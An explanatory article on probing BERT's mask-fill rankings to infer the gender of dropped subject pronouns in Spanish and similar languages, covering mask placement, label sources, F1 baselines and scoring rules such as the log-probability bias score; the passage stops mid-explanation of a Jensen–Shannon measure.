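# Probing BERT for the gender of dropped pronouns: what mask-fill rankings show and what they do not

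## What does BERT do when it fills a blank, and why ask it about dropped pronouns?

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network for processing text that a team at Google introduced in 2018. It is the best-known masked language model, a model trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides of them. After training, anyone can hide a word in a sentence and see which words the model rates as probable in the blank. Linguists and computer scientists use this to find out what a model has learned about a language.

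Some researchers have used BERT's blank-filling to study pronouns that were never in the sentence. Spanish, Italian, Japanese and many other languages let speakers leave out a subject pronoun, so a sentence about a woman can look exactly like one about a man. A researcher can insert a blank where the pronoun would go and check whether the model ranks "she" above "he" when the text is about a woman. A model that ranks the correct pronoun higher across many texts may be keeping track of whom each text is about. It may also be using some other method, and finding out which requires some knowledge of both the model and the grammar.

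### How BERT fills a blank

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of English, mostly from Wikipedia and the rest from books. Their software split the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and chose 15% of the positions at random. It replaced the token with a placeholder, called the mask, in 80% of those positions and with a random token in 10%, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. In their example, when "hairy" is chosen in "my dog is hairy", the sentence usually becomes "my dog is MASK", but it occasionally becomes "my dog is apple" or stays the same. The model has to predict the original token only at the chosen positions.

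The random and untouched tokens are there because later users would mostly feed BERT ordinary text without masks. Nothing in the input distinguishes a genuine token from a random one, so the network has to form a usable representation of every token.

A left-to-right model, such as OpenAI's early GPT, computes each prediction from the preceding words only. BERT uses the words on both sides, including words in other sentences. Devlin and colleagues gave it pairs of long text spans, totaling up to 512 tokens, so a name in one sentence can affect a prediction in the next. They also trained BERT to predict whether the second span followed the first in the original text, and found that this helped. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that later work dropped this task because its effect was insignificant. It adds that small models like BERT are still used as general tools, even though other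 designs are better at generating text.

At every position the network computes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two versions that Devlin and colleagues describe. For a masked position, an output layer turns this vector into one score for each item in the vocabulary, about 30,000 scores in all. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v))

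Here s(w) is the score of item w, and the sum runs over every item v in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary had three items, with scores of 3, 2 and 0, their exponentials would be 20.1, 7.4 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their total would give probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. A fill is an item together with its probability, and the fill ranking lists the fills from most to least probable.

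Softmax keeps the order of the scores. The ratio of two words' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their scores, so it does not depend on the scores of any other words. A word that scores one point higher than another is always about 2.7 times as probable, whether the two together have nearly all of the probability or a thousandth of it.

During training, the penalty at a chosen position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the original token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. Because the penalty depends only on this probability, training does not favour what a human reader would call understanding over other ways of predicting the token. If the hidden token was "she", the person's name, a stereotype about her job, or a stock phrase can lower the penalty by helping the model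 predict it.

BERT's ranking of possible fills can depend heavily on the text around the mask. rOpenSci's *Using a Bert model to get the predictability of words*, a tutorial for the R programming language, runs an English BERT on the proverb "The apple doesn't fall far from the MASK." The top fill is "tree", with a probability of about 50%, followed by "ground" at 14% and "sky" at 12%. The full ranking covers all 30,522 items in the vocabulary. Without the full stop at the end of the sentence, the top fill is a full stop, at 94%, and "tree" drops to seventh place with 0.02%. The mask is now at the end of the text, where English normally has punctuation. A reader who saw only the second ranking might conclude that the model had not seen the proverb in training.

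BERT's vocabulary also limits which words can appear in a ranking. Its 30,000 items cannot cover every word, so the tokenizer breaks rarer words into word pieces. "Flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. Because one mask stands for one token, "flightless" can never appear in a one-mask ranking, however well it fits, and the ranking doesn't show that it was excluded. With two masks, the model produces a separate ranking for each position. rOpenSci's software scores a longer word by adding the log-probabilities of its pieces, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, so each extra piece can only lower the score. Pronouns mostly avoid this problem because they are short and frequent, and a vocabulary normally contains them whole. "He" and "she" can therefore both appear in a one-mask ranking and be compared directly, while a rarer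 word such as Spanish "cirujana" (a woman surgeon) may not appear at all.

### Subjects that Spanish leaves out

The Spanish sentences "María nació en Sevilla. Estudió medicina." mean "María was born in Seville. She studied medicine." The second Spanish sentence has no word for "she". Its subject is a dropped subject, and languages that regularly allow this are called pro-drop languages. Fábregas (2025) notes in *Spanish Null Subjects* that a Spanish speaker can say "Ella se llama María" (her name is María) or simply "Se llama María", while the French equivalent is ungrammatical without "elle".

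Spanish can omit the subject pronoun partly because verb endings carry information about the subject. "Canto" is "I sing", "cantas" is "you sing" and "canta" is "he or she sings". The ending of "estudió" likewise marks the third person and the singular, but not gender. If José replaces María, the second sentence does not change. Only the antecedent, the earlier expression that the missing pronoun refers back to, shows whether a man or a woman studied medicine. As Fábregas points out, the third-person form also goes with "usted", the polite word for "you", so "Estudió medicina" on its own can mean that he, she or you studied medicine.

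Some other languages can leave the subject less clear than English does. Dryer, in *Expression of Pronominal Subjects*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, classifies 711 languages by how they express a subject that is not a noun. In 437 of them, an affix on the verb expresses the subject. Only 82, like English, normally require a separate pronoun in subject position. In another 61, including Japanese, only a pronoun can express the subject, and speakers often omit it. The Japanese for "read the letter" can mean that I, we, he, she or they read it.

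Adding a dropped pronoun back can change a sentence's emphasis or meaning. "Tengo un coche" and "Yo tengo un coche" both mean "I have a car", but Fábregas notes that the version with "yo" generally adds emphasis or a contrast with somebody else. "Nadie piensa que ganará la lotería" can mean that nobody expects to win the lottery himself, but with an unstressed "él" before "ganará", the winner has to be some other man. "Llueve" (it rains) takes no pronoun at all. Putting a mask in front of "estudió" therefore creates a sentence somewhat different from the one a Spanish speaker would have chosen.

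How often speakers use the pronoun varies by region. Padilla (2024), in *Subject pronoun expression in Spanish in contact with Fang in Equatorial Guinea*, cites rates from 16.2% in Huancayo, Peru, to 45% in Puerto Rico, counting only cases where the speaker could have either used or dropped the pronoun. Speakers use fewer pronouns when the subject stays the same from one clause to the next, as it does in the María example. Davis and van Schijndel (2021), in *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning*, instead measured pronouns as a share of all expressed subjects, including nouns, in grammatically annotated text. The share was 2% in Spanish, 3% in Italian and 8% in Chinese. By either measure, a pronoun is the less common choice before a Spanish verb, which by itself lowers the probability of both "él" and "ella".

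Translation made the missing gender a practical problem. An English translator of "Estudió medicina" has to write "he" or "she", but a program that translates one sentence at a time never receives the sentence that mentions María. Webster and Pitler (2020), in *Scalable Cross Lingual Pivots to Model Pronoun Gender for Translation*, attribute errors in pronoun gender to a poor understanding of the whole document. The text does not mark the gender of a dropped pronoun, so a system must infer it from other mentions of the same person. Pronouns are hard to translate between languages in general. Participants in a *Shared Task* on cross-lingual pronoun prediction had to predict the right pronoun in cases such as English "it", which may become "il", "elle" or "cela" in French.

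BERT was an obvious candidate for predicting dropped pronouns because its input can include the earlier sentences. *Repairing Pronouns in Translation with BERT-Based Post-Editing* (2021) describes a repair module for Japanese-to-English translation. A BERT model with extra training predicts the English pronoun from the Japanese source, and rules then correct the finished translation. In one example, the module changes "He was created in Washington" to "She was created in Washington" but does not change the odd verb "created".

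### Which gender is in question

"Gender" has two senses here that are easy to confuse. Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes, and the words that agree with a noun change form to match its class. "Mesa" (table) is feminine and takes the article "la", though a table isn't female. "Víctima" (victim) is feminine even when the victim is a man. In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, Cao and Daumé III (2019) define referential gender as what connects an expression to someone outside the language and identifies that person as female, male or of no specified gender, so it exists only where the text refers to someone.

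A dropped-subject test is about referential gender. The María example can mislead because "medicina" is a grammatically feminine noun. Its gender has no bearing on who studied it, and a model that favoured "ella" because of a nearby feminine noun would give the right answer for María and the wrong one for José. Researchers who work on languages with grammatical gender have to deliberately distinguish it from referential gender. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), for example, studies languages that all have grammatical gender but infers the gender of the people described from referential and lexical gender.

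Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother" or "waitress", so a word can have it without referring to a particular person. *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (2022) gives the example "Every stuntman needs to rehearse his stunts", where "his" follows from the word "stuntman" even though the sentence isn't about a specific individual. English has lexical and referential gender but, on the usual view, no grammatical gender.

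Cao and Daumé III also warn against inferring a person's real-world gender from the pronoun that fits their name. A text can misgender someone, and some people use neither "he" nor "she". The correct answer in such a test is the gender the text gives the person, and a test with only two labels leaves out anyone the text describes as neither male nor female.

### Probes and scores

Researchers call such a test a probe, a word with two meanings in this field. For dropped pronouns, it means inserting a mask, running the model and reading the ranking. Davis and van Schijndel did this in English with sentences such as "the man admired the woman because MASK was there". BERT gave "he" a score of 0.01 and "she" a score of 0.97. Because the two people differ in gender, the scores also show which of them BERT ranks as the likelier referent. This kind of probe needs no training of its own and can use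 untuned BERT (BERT with only its original training). For the Spanish example, the input would be "María nació en Sevilla. MASK estudió medicina.", and a scoring rule would then turn the ranking into the label "feminine" or "masculine".

The other kind of probe is a separate classifier. A researcher collects the model's internal vectors for many sentences, labels each one correctly, and trains a small program to predict the label from the vector. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this method and its weaknesses. The classifier may memorise its training examples, in which case its accuracy reflects the classifier more than the model. Even when the vectors do contain the information, the model may not use it in its own predictions. The mask-fill ranking avoids both problems because it is the model's own prediction, but details unrelated to gender, such as a missing full stop, can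 also affect it.

Once every dropped subject in a test has a label, researchers usually report precision, recall and F1. Suppose a test contains 100 dropped subjects, 40 referring to women and 60 to men. A method labels 30 of them feminine and is right about 24. Its precision for "feminine" is the share of those labels that are correct, 24/30 or 0.80. Its recall is the share of the women that it found, 24/40 or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

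F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60) = 0.69

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. A method that always answers "masculine" would be right about 60 of the 100 subjects, but its feminine F1 would be zero. The measure is more lenient towards a method that always answers "feminine", which would get a recall of 1, a precision of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.57 without using the text at all. A middling F1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the subjects are actually feminine.

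Webster and Pitler report that neural translation models score an F1 of 30 to 51% on dropped feminine pronouns in Spanish. Models that default to "he" when the gender is unclear would produce low scores like these, but so would models that guess at random on a test with few women.

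## How is BERT asked for the gender of a subject that is not there, and how well does it answer?

Stella (2021), in *A Dataset for Studying Gender Bias in Translation*, gives an example of a common translation error. The Spanish text is "Marie Curie nació en Varsovia. Recibió el Premio Nobel en 1903 y en 1911." The second sentence drops its subject, and the English translation begins it with "He received".

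To test BERT on the same gap, a researcher finds the verb that has no subject, "recibió", and inserts a mask in front of it: "Marie Curie nació en Varsovia. MASK recibió el Premio Nobel en 1903 y en 1911." The researcher then runs the model, looks up "ella" and "él" in the fill ranking, and checks whether the higher-ranked pronoun matches the correct label, "feminine". This is easy to do by hand for one sentence, but automating it for thousands requires several decisions, each of which can change the score.

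### Finding the verb and placing the mask

Researchers can find verbs without a subject by searching a treebank, a collection of sentences that linguists have annotated with grammatical relations. *Multilingual BERT has an accent* (2022), a study of how English influences multilingual models, used a Spanish treebank to collect 2,656 sentences with no subject linked to the main verb, but only 283 in which the main verb's subject was a pronoun.

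The annotation helps because a Spanish subject can follow its verb. *Italian and Spanish Null Subjects* (Russo, Loáiciga and Gulati, 2012) quotes a speech from the European Parliament that begins "Se produjo el secuestro de un buque atunero" (the hijacking of a tuna boat took place). A program that looked for a subject only before the verb would miss the subject "el secuestro" and insert a mask where no subject is missing.

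Selecting sentences by their main verb also misses some useful cases. The treebank's annotation scheme treats the noun rather than the verb as the core of a sentence like "Es una buena médica" (she is a good doctor), so the search skips it. The search also misses verbs in subordinate clauses, even though their subjects are often dropped.

Other verbs pass the filter but have no subject to recover, such as the impersonal verbs "llueve" (it rains) and "hay" (there is). Russo and colleagues went through samples of 1,000 Spanish sentences by hand. In parliamentary speeches by native speakers, 26% of the verbs had a dropped personal subject and 10% were impersonal. In economic news the figures were 10% and 5%, and in a parliamentary sample that included translated speeches they were 23% and 18%. Impersonal verbs made up between 27% and 43% of verbs without an expressed subject. If a program puts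 a mask before "hay", BERT still gives "ella" and "él" some probability, and the program records a gender for a subject that doesn't exist.

The verb form can also leave the person unclear. In the sentence about the tuna boat, "cuando faenaba en aguas internacionales" (when it was fishing in international waters) uses the imperfect tense, where "I" and "he, she or it" share one form. Its-2, a rule-based translation program from the University of Geneva, wrongly translated the dropped subject into French as "je" (I), and did the same with "recibía un salario fijo" (he received a fixed salary). In a BERT probe, "yo" (I) may rank first before such a verb. If the subject really is the speaker, comparing "él" with "ella" is meaningless. A researcher can avoid this by using only verbs like "recibió", whose form excludes "I", but the test then leaves out most descriptions of habits and background.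 Spanish speakers also seldom use "él" or "ella" for things such as the boat, so a test of referential gender should include only verbs whose subject is a person.

Dropped pronouns are harder to find in Chinese, because verbs do not change with the subject and speakers drop objects as well. *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (Li, Chen and He, 2026) tested whether seven language models could locate every dropped pronoun in a set of annotated documents, and their F1 scores ranged from 3% to 38%. When the models were shown the gaps and asked whether each one referred to anyone in particular, six of the seven answered yes almost every time, even though some gaps stood for people in general, as in an instruction to take off one's shoes before entering a room. A probe of Chinese therefore depends heavily on human annotation.

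Next, the researcher must decide how much surrounding text to include. Without the sentence about Warsaw, BERT could use only the Nobel Prize and the dates. In *Repairing Pronouns in Translation with BERT-Based Post-Editing*, Pryzant varied the number of Japanese sentences given to a BERT classifier. Only sentences before the target improved its pronoun predictions, so most experiments included four of them and none after it.

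That choice would not suit every Spanish text. *MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024), a test set for gender errors in translation, includes sentences such as "Vino de inmediato cuando se enteró porque es una buena bibliotecaria" (she came right away when she found out because she is a good librarian). Only the last words, "una buena bibliotecaria", show the person's gender, and BERT can use them only if the researcher leaves them in. In another example from the set, the clue is in the following sentence, which a window of earlier text would leave out. Longer passages have a drawback too, since they often mention more people.

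The mask must also go where a subject pronoun would. In Spanish, that is before "no" and any object pronouns, as in "ella no lo sabía" (she did not know it). A mask between "no" and "sabía" would tend to produce "lo" or "la", which are object pronouns and don't indicate the subject's gender. Some models distinguish capital letters and treat "Ella" and "ella" as separate fills. Davis and van Schijndel lowercased their test sentences because nearly all their models ignored capitals.

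BERT may fill even a well-placed mask with something other than a pronoun. "Después" (afterwards) or a surname could come before "recibió", so the researcher needs a rule for inferring a gender from the whole ranking.

### Where the correct labels come from

For famous people, a researcher can take the gender label from an encyclopedia. Stella describes a Google test set of translated Wikipedia biographies, each 8 to 15 sentences long. The Spanish translations drop pronouns wherever possible. Google labelled each person "feminine" or "masculine" from words such as "she", "son" or "father" in Wikipedia. According to Google Research, the set has 63 biographies of women, 63 of men and 12 texts about rock bands and sports teams. It includes one woman and one man for each combination of nine occupations and seven world regions, so a model that guessed from the occupation alone would gain little.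 The texts about bands and teams test whether a system produces "he" or "she" when neither is right.

A biography's gender label applies to its main subject, so it would be wrong for a sentence about Marie Curie's husband. Robinson and colleagues avoid this problem in their translations into English by using only passages with a single gendered person, which lets a program score each translation by checking its pronouns. Using only these passages also makes the test easier, because any clue to gender points to the right answer.

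Some sentences have no correct gender label. *Translate With Care* (2025) includes an Azerbaijani text about a woman named Pauline and a man named Atif, followed by a statement that "o" is compassionate and kind. "O" can mean "he" or "she", and the reference translation uses "one". The pronoun is not dropped here, but a dropped Spanish subject can be just as ambiguous. If a test allows only "feminine" and "masculine" as answers, it will count a guess about such a sentence as knowledge about half the time.

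Labelling thousands of sentences by hand is slow, so Webster and Pitler developed a way to produce gender labels automatically, which they call cross-lingual pivoting. It takes the missing information from a language that expresses it. Suppose a Spanish text has "Estudió medicina" and the matching English text has "She studied medicine." The writer of the English sentence had to choose a pronoun, and "she" supplies the label "feminine" for the Spanish verb. Hiding the English text then leaves a Spanish example with a known answer.

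Any method of this kind depends on matching the right words across the two languages. Li and colleagues had trouble with this when they tried an existing program that scores translations of Chinese dropped pronouns by finding the corresponding English pronouns. They judged its results poor, partly because a good translation may use a name or a noun instead. A pivot gets no pronoun from such a translation. A researcher collecting training examples can discard these cases, but discarding them from a test set could make the remaining sentences unrepresentative.

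### What Webster and Pitler found

Webster and Pitler used their labels to fine-tune BERT, training it further to predict gender. The fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 92% on dropped feminine pronouns in Spanish. Untuned BERT scored between 54% and 71%, above the 30–51% of the neural translation models.

BERT reached 92% after training on labelled examples, so that score doesn't show how much it had already learned in pretraining. The scores of untuned BERT are more direct evidence of that, but they are harder to interpret because a method can get a fairly high feminine F1 without reading the text.

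In the earlier example with 40 women among 100 subjects, always answering "feminine" gave an F1 of 57%. If a share p of the subjects in a test are women, this method has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its feminine F1 is:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Tossing a fair coin gives about the same precision but finds only half of the women, so its F1 is about p / (p + 0.5), where p is the precision.

| Share of feminine cases | F1 of always answering "feminine" | F1 of tossing a coin |
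|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 17% |
| 30% | 46% | 38% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 70% | 82% | 58% |

Untuned BERT's scores of 54–71% are not enough to show that it used the context at all, because always answering "feminine" could score as high, depending on the share of feminine cases. That constant answer would score 54% if 37% of the cases were feminine and 71% if 55% were. On a balanced test, it would score well above 54% and only slightly below 71%. If 30% of the cases were feminine, both of BERT's scores would beat it. The fine-tuned score of 92% is much stronger evidence, because a constant answer would reach it only if about 85% of the cases were feminine.

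A score below this baseline does not prove that a model has learned nothing, either. Suppose a test has 50 women and 50 men, and a method answers "masculine" unless the evidence is strong. It answers "feminine" only 20 times and is right in 19 of those cases. Its precision is 95% and its recall is 38%, which gives an F1 of 54%, while always answering "feminine" would score 67%. Yet the cautious method gets 68 of the 100 cases right, against 50 for the constant answer. Feminine F1 does not show this difference, so results should also include accuracy, or F1 for both genders, along with the share of feminine cases.

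BERT is also hard to compare with the translation models because their tasks differ. A translation model has to produce a whole sentence and may leave the pronoun out or use a name, while a classifier only has to decide the gender. The gap between 30–51% and 92% shows that a specialised classifier could be useful to a translator, but it does not show that BERT's pretraining taught it more about gender than the translation models had learned.

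### Using the predictions in translation

Webster and Pitler passed their classifier's labels to a neural translation model. The model still translated each sentence independently, so it could process many in parallel. The label gave it information about gender that the sentence lacked.

A translation model can use such information through an older technique called gender tagging. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives the example of changing "I'm happy" to "MALE I'm happy" before translating it into French, where a man says "heureux" and a woman says "heureuse". This requires knowing the speaker's gender in advance. A classifier can predict it, but will sometimes be wrong.

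Errors in the tags need not make translations much worse. *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (2020) tested automatic gender tags on English sentences that each contain one pronoun. RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, predicted whom the pronoun referred to, and the researchers derived the tag from that prediction. The automatic tags matched human tags in 84% of the sentences. Translations made with the automatic tags were only slightly less accurate than those made with the correct tags.

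Pryzant used BERT after translation instead of before it. The motivation was a small survey of how Google Translate put the opening paragraphs of Japanese Wikipedia articles into English. The articles were about the people on *Time* magazine's 2019 list of the 100 most influential people, and 62% of the critical errors involved missing or wrong pronouns. In the paragraph on the tennis player Naomi Osaka, the translation called her a female player and then "he".

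A follow-up experiment measured how much these errors matter to readers. Pryzant corrected only the pronouns in one set of translations and random other words in another, adjusting the amount of correction so that both sets had the same BLEU score. BLEU is a standard measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Bilingual evaluators rated the versions with corrected pronouns 0.57 points better than the originals on a five-point scale, while the random corrections made no clear difference. BLEU can therefore miss much of the harm a wrong pronoun does.

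The repair program fine-tunes a multilingual BERT to choose among "I", "you", "he", "she", "they" and "we". The training labels come from the English side of paired texts, as in a pivot. The classifier computes a probability for each pronoun from the vector of a special token at the start of the input, rather than by filling a mask. Rules then replace the pronoun in the translation and adjust the verb, and a simple language model rejects edits that make the sentence too improbable.

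On Wikipedia articles about Kyoto, the program changed fewer than 1% of the translations. Evaluators rated the changed ones 21% better on average, while BLEU rose from 13.8 to 14.7.

In the Kyoto test, the precision and recall that Pryzant reports for the classifier work out to an F1 of 90% for "he" and 60% for "she". These scores also need to be compared with a baseline, because 78.2% of the correct answers were "he" and only 6.2% were "she". A program that always answered "he" would get an F1 of 88% for "he", and one that always answered "she" would get 12% for "she". The classifier's 60% for "she" is therefore much stronger evidence that it used the text than its 90% for "he".

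Some of the model's mistakes also show how it used the text. It predicted "she" for a man named Naoe Takegawa (竹川直枝). Its attention, which measures how strongly it weights each part of the input, was concentrated on 枝, a character common in women's names in earlier periods. Pryzant attributes 18% of the most severe errors to misused context of this kind and another 18% to bias, such as calling female politicians "he".

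### Dropped pronouns in current translation systems

Translation programs have long had trouble with dropped pronouns. *Translation of Pronominal Anaphora between English and Spanish* (2003) reports that the commercial program Systran made 334 errors on 775 Spanish pronouns, 293 of which involved dropped pronouns. In 2021, Stella reported that Google's models with access to context made 67% fewer gender errors on the biographies than its earlier models.

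By the end of 2023, general-purpose language models did well on short passages with clear gender clues. Robinson and colleagues tested seven systems on translation into English from a range of languages, and overall accuracy was between 92.7% and 99.1%. All seven did worse when the correct pronoun was "she" than when it was "he". Five of them did worst on the set of passages in which the clue comes late, as in the librarian example. Gemini Pro was 97.8% accurate overall, but only 71.4% accurate on its weakest combination of language, gender and type of passage.

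More recent results are less encouraging. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Japanese and English, notes that systems often recover dropped pronouns incorrectly and give people the wrong gender. In the Chinese study by Li and colleagues, bilingual annotators checked how seven models translated 269 dropped pronouns, and each model got only 35% to 44% right. The models were not the strongest available, since the researchers left out more expensive ones.

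These figures are much lower than those of Robinson and colleagues partly because the tests differ. The Chinese texts include telephone calls and broadcast conversations, and any misreading of a dropped pronoun counts as an error. In one example, the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote that "I" was thinking of an uncle when the speaker was describing what somebody else had said. A test that only compares "he" with "she" would not detect this error of grammatical person.

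Li and colleagues also repeated the translations with the position of every dropped pronoun marked in the Chinese text. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 36% to 79%, and all the other models improved. A general instruction to watch for dropped pronouns helped much less. Inserting a mask before a Spanish verb likewise marks where the missing subject belongs, so a mask-fill score doesn't measure whether BERT can find where a subject was dropped, which translation systems have to do.

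## How is a ranked list of fills turned into a gender?

Nearly all the items in a fill ranking are neither "ella" nor "él", so a researcher has to choose a scoring rule to turn the ranking into a gender label. Researchers use several rules, and two rules can give opposite labels for the same ranking.

An invented ranking makes this easier to see. Suppose a Spanish model receives "María nació en Sevilla. MASK estudió medicina." and these are its six most probable fills:

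| Rank | Fill | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | También | also | 0.20 |
| 2 | Se | reflexive pronoun | 0.15 |
| 3 | El | the (masculine) | 0.09 |
| 4 | María | a woman's name | 0.08 |
| 5 | Ella | she | 0.06 |
| 6 | Él | he | 0.03 |

The rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.39.

Real Spanish rankings can also contain few or no subject pronouns. *MarIA* (2021), which introduced a family of Spanish models, lists the top five fills for "Le gustaban mucho, pero no MASK podía comprarlas porque eran demasiado caras" (he or she liked them a lot but could not buy them because they were too expensive). The lists for three models include words such as "se", "siempre" (always) and "las" (them), and none of the three includes a subject pronoun. The mask comes after "no", where a subject pronoun would not fit, so this example doesn't show how often "ella" (she) appears in the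 right position. But "las" is feminine because it refers to the things for sale, so a rule that accepted any feminine pronoun would record their gender instead of the dropped subject's.

### Rules that use only the order

The simplest rule takes the gender of the top fill. In the invented ranking, the top fill is "También", which has no gender, so the rule gives no answer. The rule works better in English, where a sentence normally needs a subject. In the example from Davis and van Schijndel, "she" alone had a score of 0.97.

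Another rule goes down the ranking as far as position k and stops at the first gendered pronoun. If w(r) is the fill at rank r, the rule is:

label = gender of w(r), for the smallest r ≤ k where w(r) is "ella" or "él"

If neither pronoun is in the top k, there is no label. The invented ranking yields no label with k = 4 and "feminine" with k = 5. The choice of k can be arbitrary. *PronounFlow* (2023), which describes a program for predicting missing pronouns, keeps two candidates per mask "for simplicity reasons".

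If k covers the whole vocabulary, the rule always picks the more probable of the two pronouns. A smaller k never changes "feminine" to "masculine", but it gives no answer when both pronouns rank below the top k. Their ranks depend partly on words unrelated to gender, since a few more adverbs like "también" could push both pronouns out of the top five.

Allowing other gendered words changes the result again. If names count, "María" in fourth place makes the label "feminine" even with k = 4. In a real example, *BERTIN* (2022) reports a Spanish model's top five fills for a sentence about washing up that begins "Dile a tu MASK" (tell your MASK). In order, they are "hijo" (son), "madre" (mother), "jefe" (male boss), "pareja" (partner) and "suegra" (mother-in-law). The first gendered word is masculine. A majority vote is tied at two each, unless the researcher counts "pareja", which is grammatically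 feminine but can refer to a man. The list gives no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether the masculine or the feminine words were more probable in total.

### Rules that use the probabilities

With the probabilities available, a researcher can compare the two pronouns directly. The feminine share of the pair is:

F = p(ella) / (p(ella) + p(él))

In the example, F = 0.06 / 0.09, or 0.67. The usual cutoff is 0.5, so the label is "feminine". A more cautious researcher could answer "feminine" only above 0.6 and "masculine" only below 0.4, and give no answer in between. If the model is case-sensitive, the researcher should add the probabilities of "Ella" and "ella" before dividing.

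The feminine share does not depend on "También" or any other competitor, so it is useful in a language where pronouns are uncommon. However, it does not show how much probability the pronouns have. The two pronouns together have 0.98 in the English example from Davis and van Schijndel and 0.09 in the invented Spanish one. F would still be 0.67 in the Spanish example if "Ella" had 0.0006 and "Él" had 0.0003.

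The same formula works for longer lists of words. If L(f) is a list of feminine words and L(m) a list of masculine ones, then:

F = Σ p(w in L(f)) / (Σ p(w in L(f)) + Σ p(w in L(m)))

Adding "María" to the feminine list raises F to 0.14 / 0.17, or 0.82. Some of that increase may come from the model repeating the name, which is in the previous sentence. The lists also need to be comparable, because if the feminine list has more words, or more common ones, F will be higher even for a model that has no information about the person.

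Even with matched lists, 0.5 may not be a neutral value. *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages* (Kaneko, Imankulova and colleagues, 2022) builds on an earlier finding that masculine words are more frequent in the models' training text. As a result, models on average give higher likelihoods to sentences with masculine words, whether or not the sentences fit a stereotype. When Kaneko and colleagues compared Spanish sentences about men with Spanish sentences about women, the masculine sentence had the higher likelihood in 51% to 52% of comparisons, weighted by the similarity of the two sentences. This masculine lean is slight, but it could be much stronger for a single template or verb.

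### Subtracting what the model would have predicted anyway

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, deal with this lean by running the model twice. To measure how strongly BERT associates "he" with programmers, they first give it "MASK is a programmer" and record the probability of "he". They then mask "programmer" as well, which leaves "MASK is a MASK", and record the probability of "he" at the first mask. This second probability is the prior, meaning what the model predicts from the sentence structure alone. The association is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the prior. The log-probability bias score is the difference between the associations of two words, here written so that a positive score favours "ella":

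B = log(p(ella) / p₀(ella)) − log(p(él) / p₀(él))

In the Spanish example the informative word is "María", so the second input would be "MASK nació en Sevilla. MASK estudió medicina." The researcher would read the ranking at the second mask. Suppose that "Ella" now has 0.02 and "Él" 0.06, again invented numbers. Then:

B = log(0.06 / 0.02) − log(0.03 / 0.06) = 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79

Rearranging the formula shows what it measures:

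B = log(p(ella) / p(él)) − log(p₀(ella) / p₀(él))

Without the name, the odds of "ella" against "él" were 1 to 3. With the name they are 2 to 1, which is six times higher, so B is the logarithm of 6, or 1.79. B measures only how far the name moved the odds. If the name had raised "Ella" from 0.01 to 0.03 while "Él" stayed at 0.06, B would be 1.10, clearly in favour of "ella", although the model would still rank "Él" higher. The corrected score is better evidence of whether BERT uses the name at all, but the uncorrected comparison matters more to a translator who needs one pronoun.

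The correction depends on what the researcher masks. In a biography, "hija" (daughter) and "actriz" (actress) may also show that the person is a woman. If only the name is masked, these words raise the prior for "ella" and shrink the score. If all the clues are masked, the model has to predict from a text full of gaps. Masking a word also may not hide its length. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020), which applies this kind of masking to English and German, gives each token of a profession its own mask. A name split into three pieces would leave three masks in the same way, and the model could still use that number as a clue.

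Kurita and colleagues tested their score on five sets of words from an older test that compares word vectors. They first had to replace many of the words with common ones such as "he" and "she", because the originals made the templates ungrammatical and the probabilities unreliable. Their score showed a significant association in BERT for all five sets, while the older test showed none.

Their other results suggest that the prior doesn't remove every general preference for "he". BERT associated "he" more strongly than "she" with 80% of positive character adjectives, 79% of negative ones, and 88.5% of the job titles in a sample of well-paid public employees. The similar figures for positive and negative adjectives could mean that English texts use more of both about men, or that "MASK is MASK" is a poor baseline for sentences with a real adjective in them.

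The score is still in use. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) includes it in a Python package, along with a version for more than two groups. That version takes the variance of log(p(w) / p₀(w)) over all the words compared. For the two Spanish pronouns above, the variance is 0.80, the square of half of 1.79. Swapping the log ratios of "Él" and "Ella" would give the same variance, so it measures how unevenly a clue affected the words but can't be used to assign a gender label.

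### What a rank leaves out

A rank records which pronoun is ahead but not by how much. "Ella" at 0.031 and "Él" at 0.030 give the same label as "Ella" at 0.06 and "Él" at 0.0001, although the first pair is almost a tie.

Steinborn, Dufter and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach and Dataset for Probing Gender Stereotypes*, study this loss in a related test that uses pairs of sentences such as "Robert is a pilot" and "Olivia is a pilot". An earlier method, CrowS-Pairs, masks the words the two sentences share, one at a time, and adds up the log-probabilities of the correct words for each sentence. A pair counts as 1 if the more stereotypical sentence has the higher total and as 0 otherwise, so a small difference counts as much as a large one.

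Steinborn and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical biased model that has a 55% chance of scoring 1 on each pair. On 200 pairs, its expected score is 55%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. An unbiased model's expected score is 50%, less than two standard errors away, so 200 pairs are too few to tell the two models apart reliably.

Their alternative uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. One distribution is the model's, and the other gives a probability of 1 to the correct word. In that case the divergence depends only on p, the probability that the model gave to the correct word:

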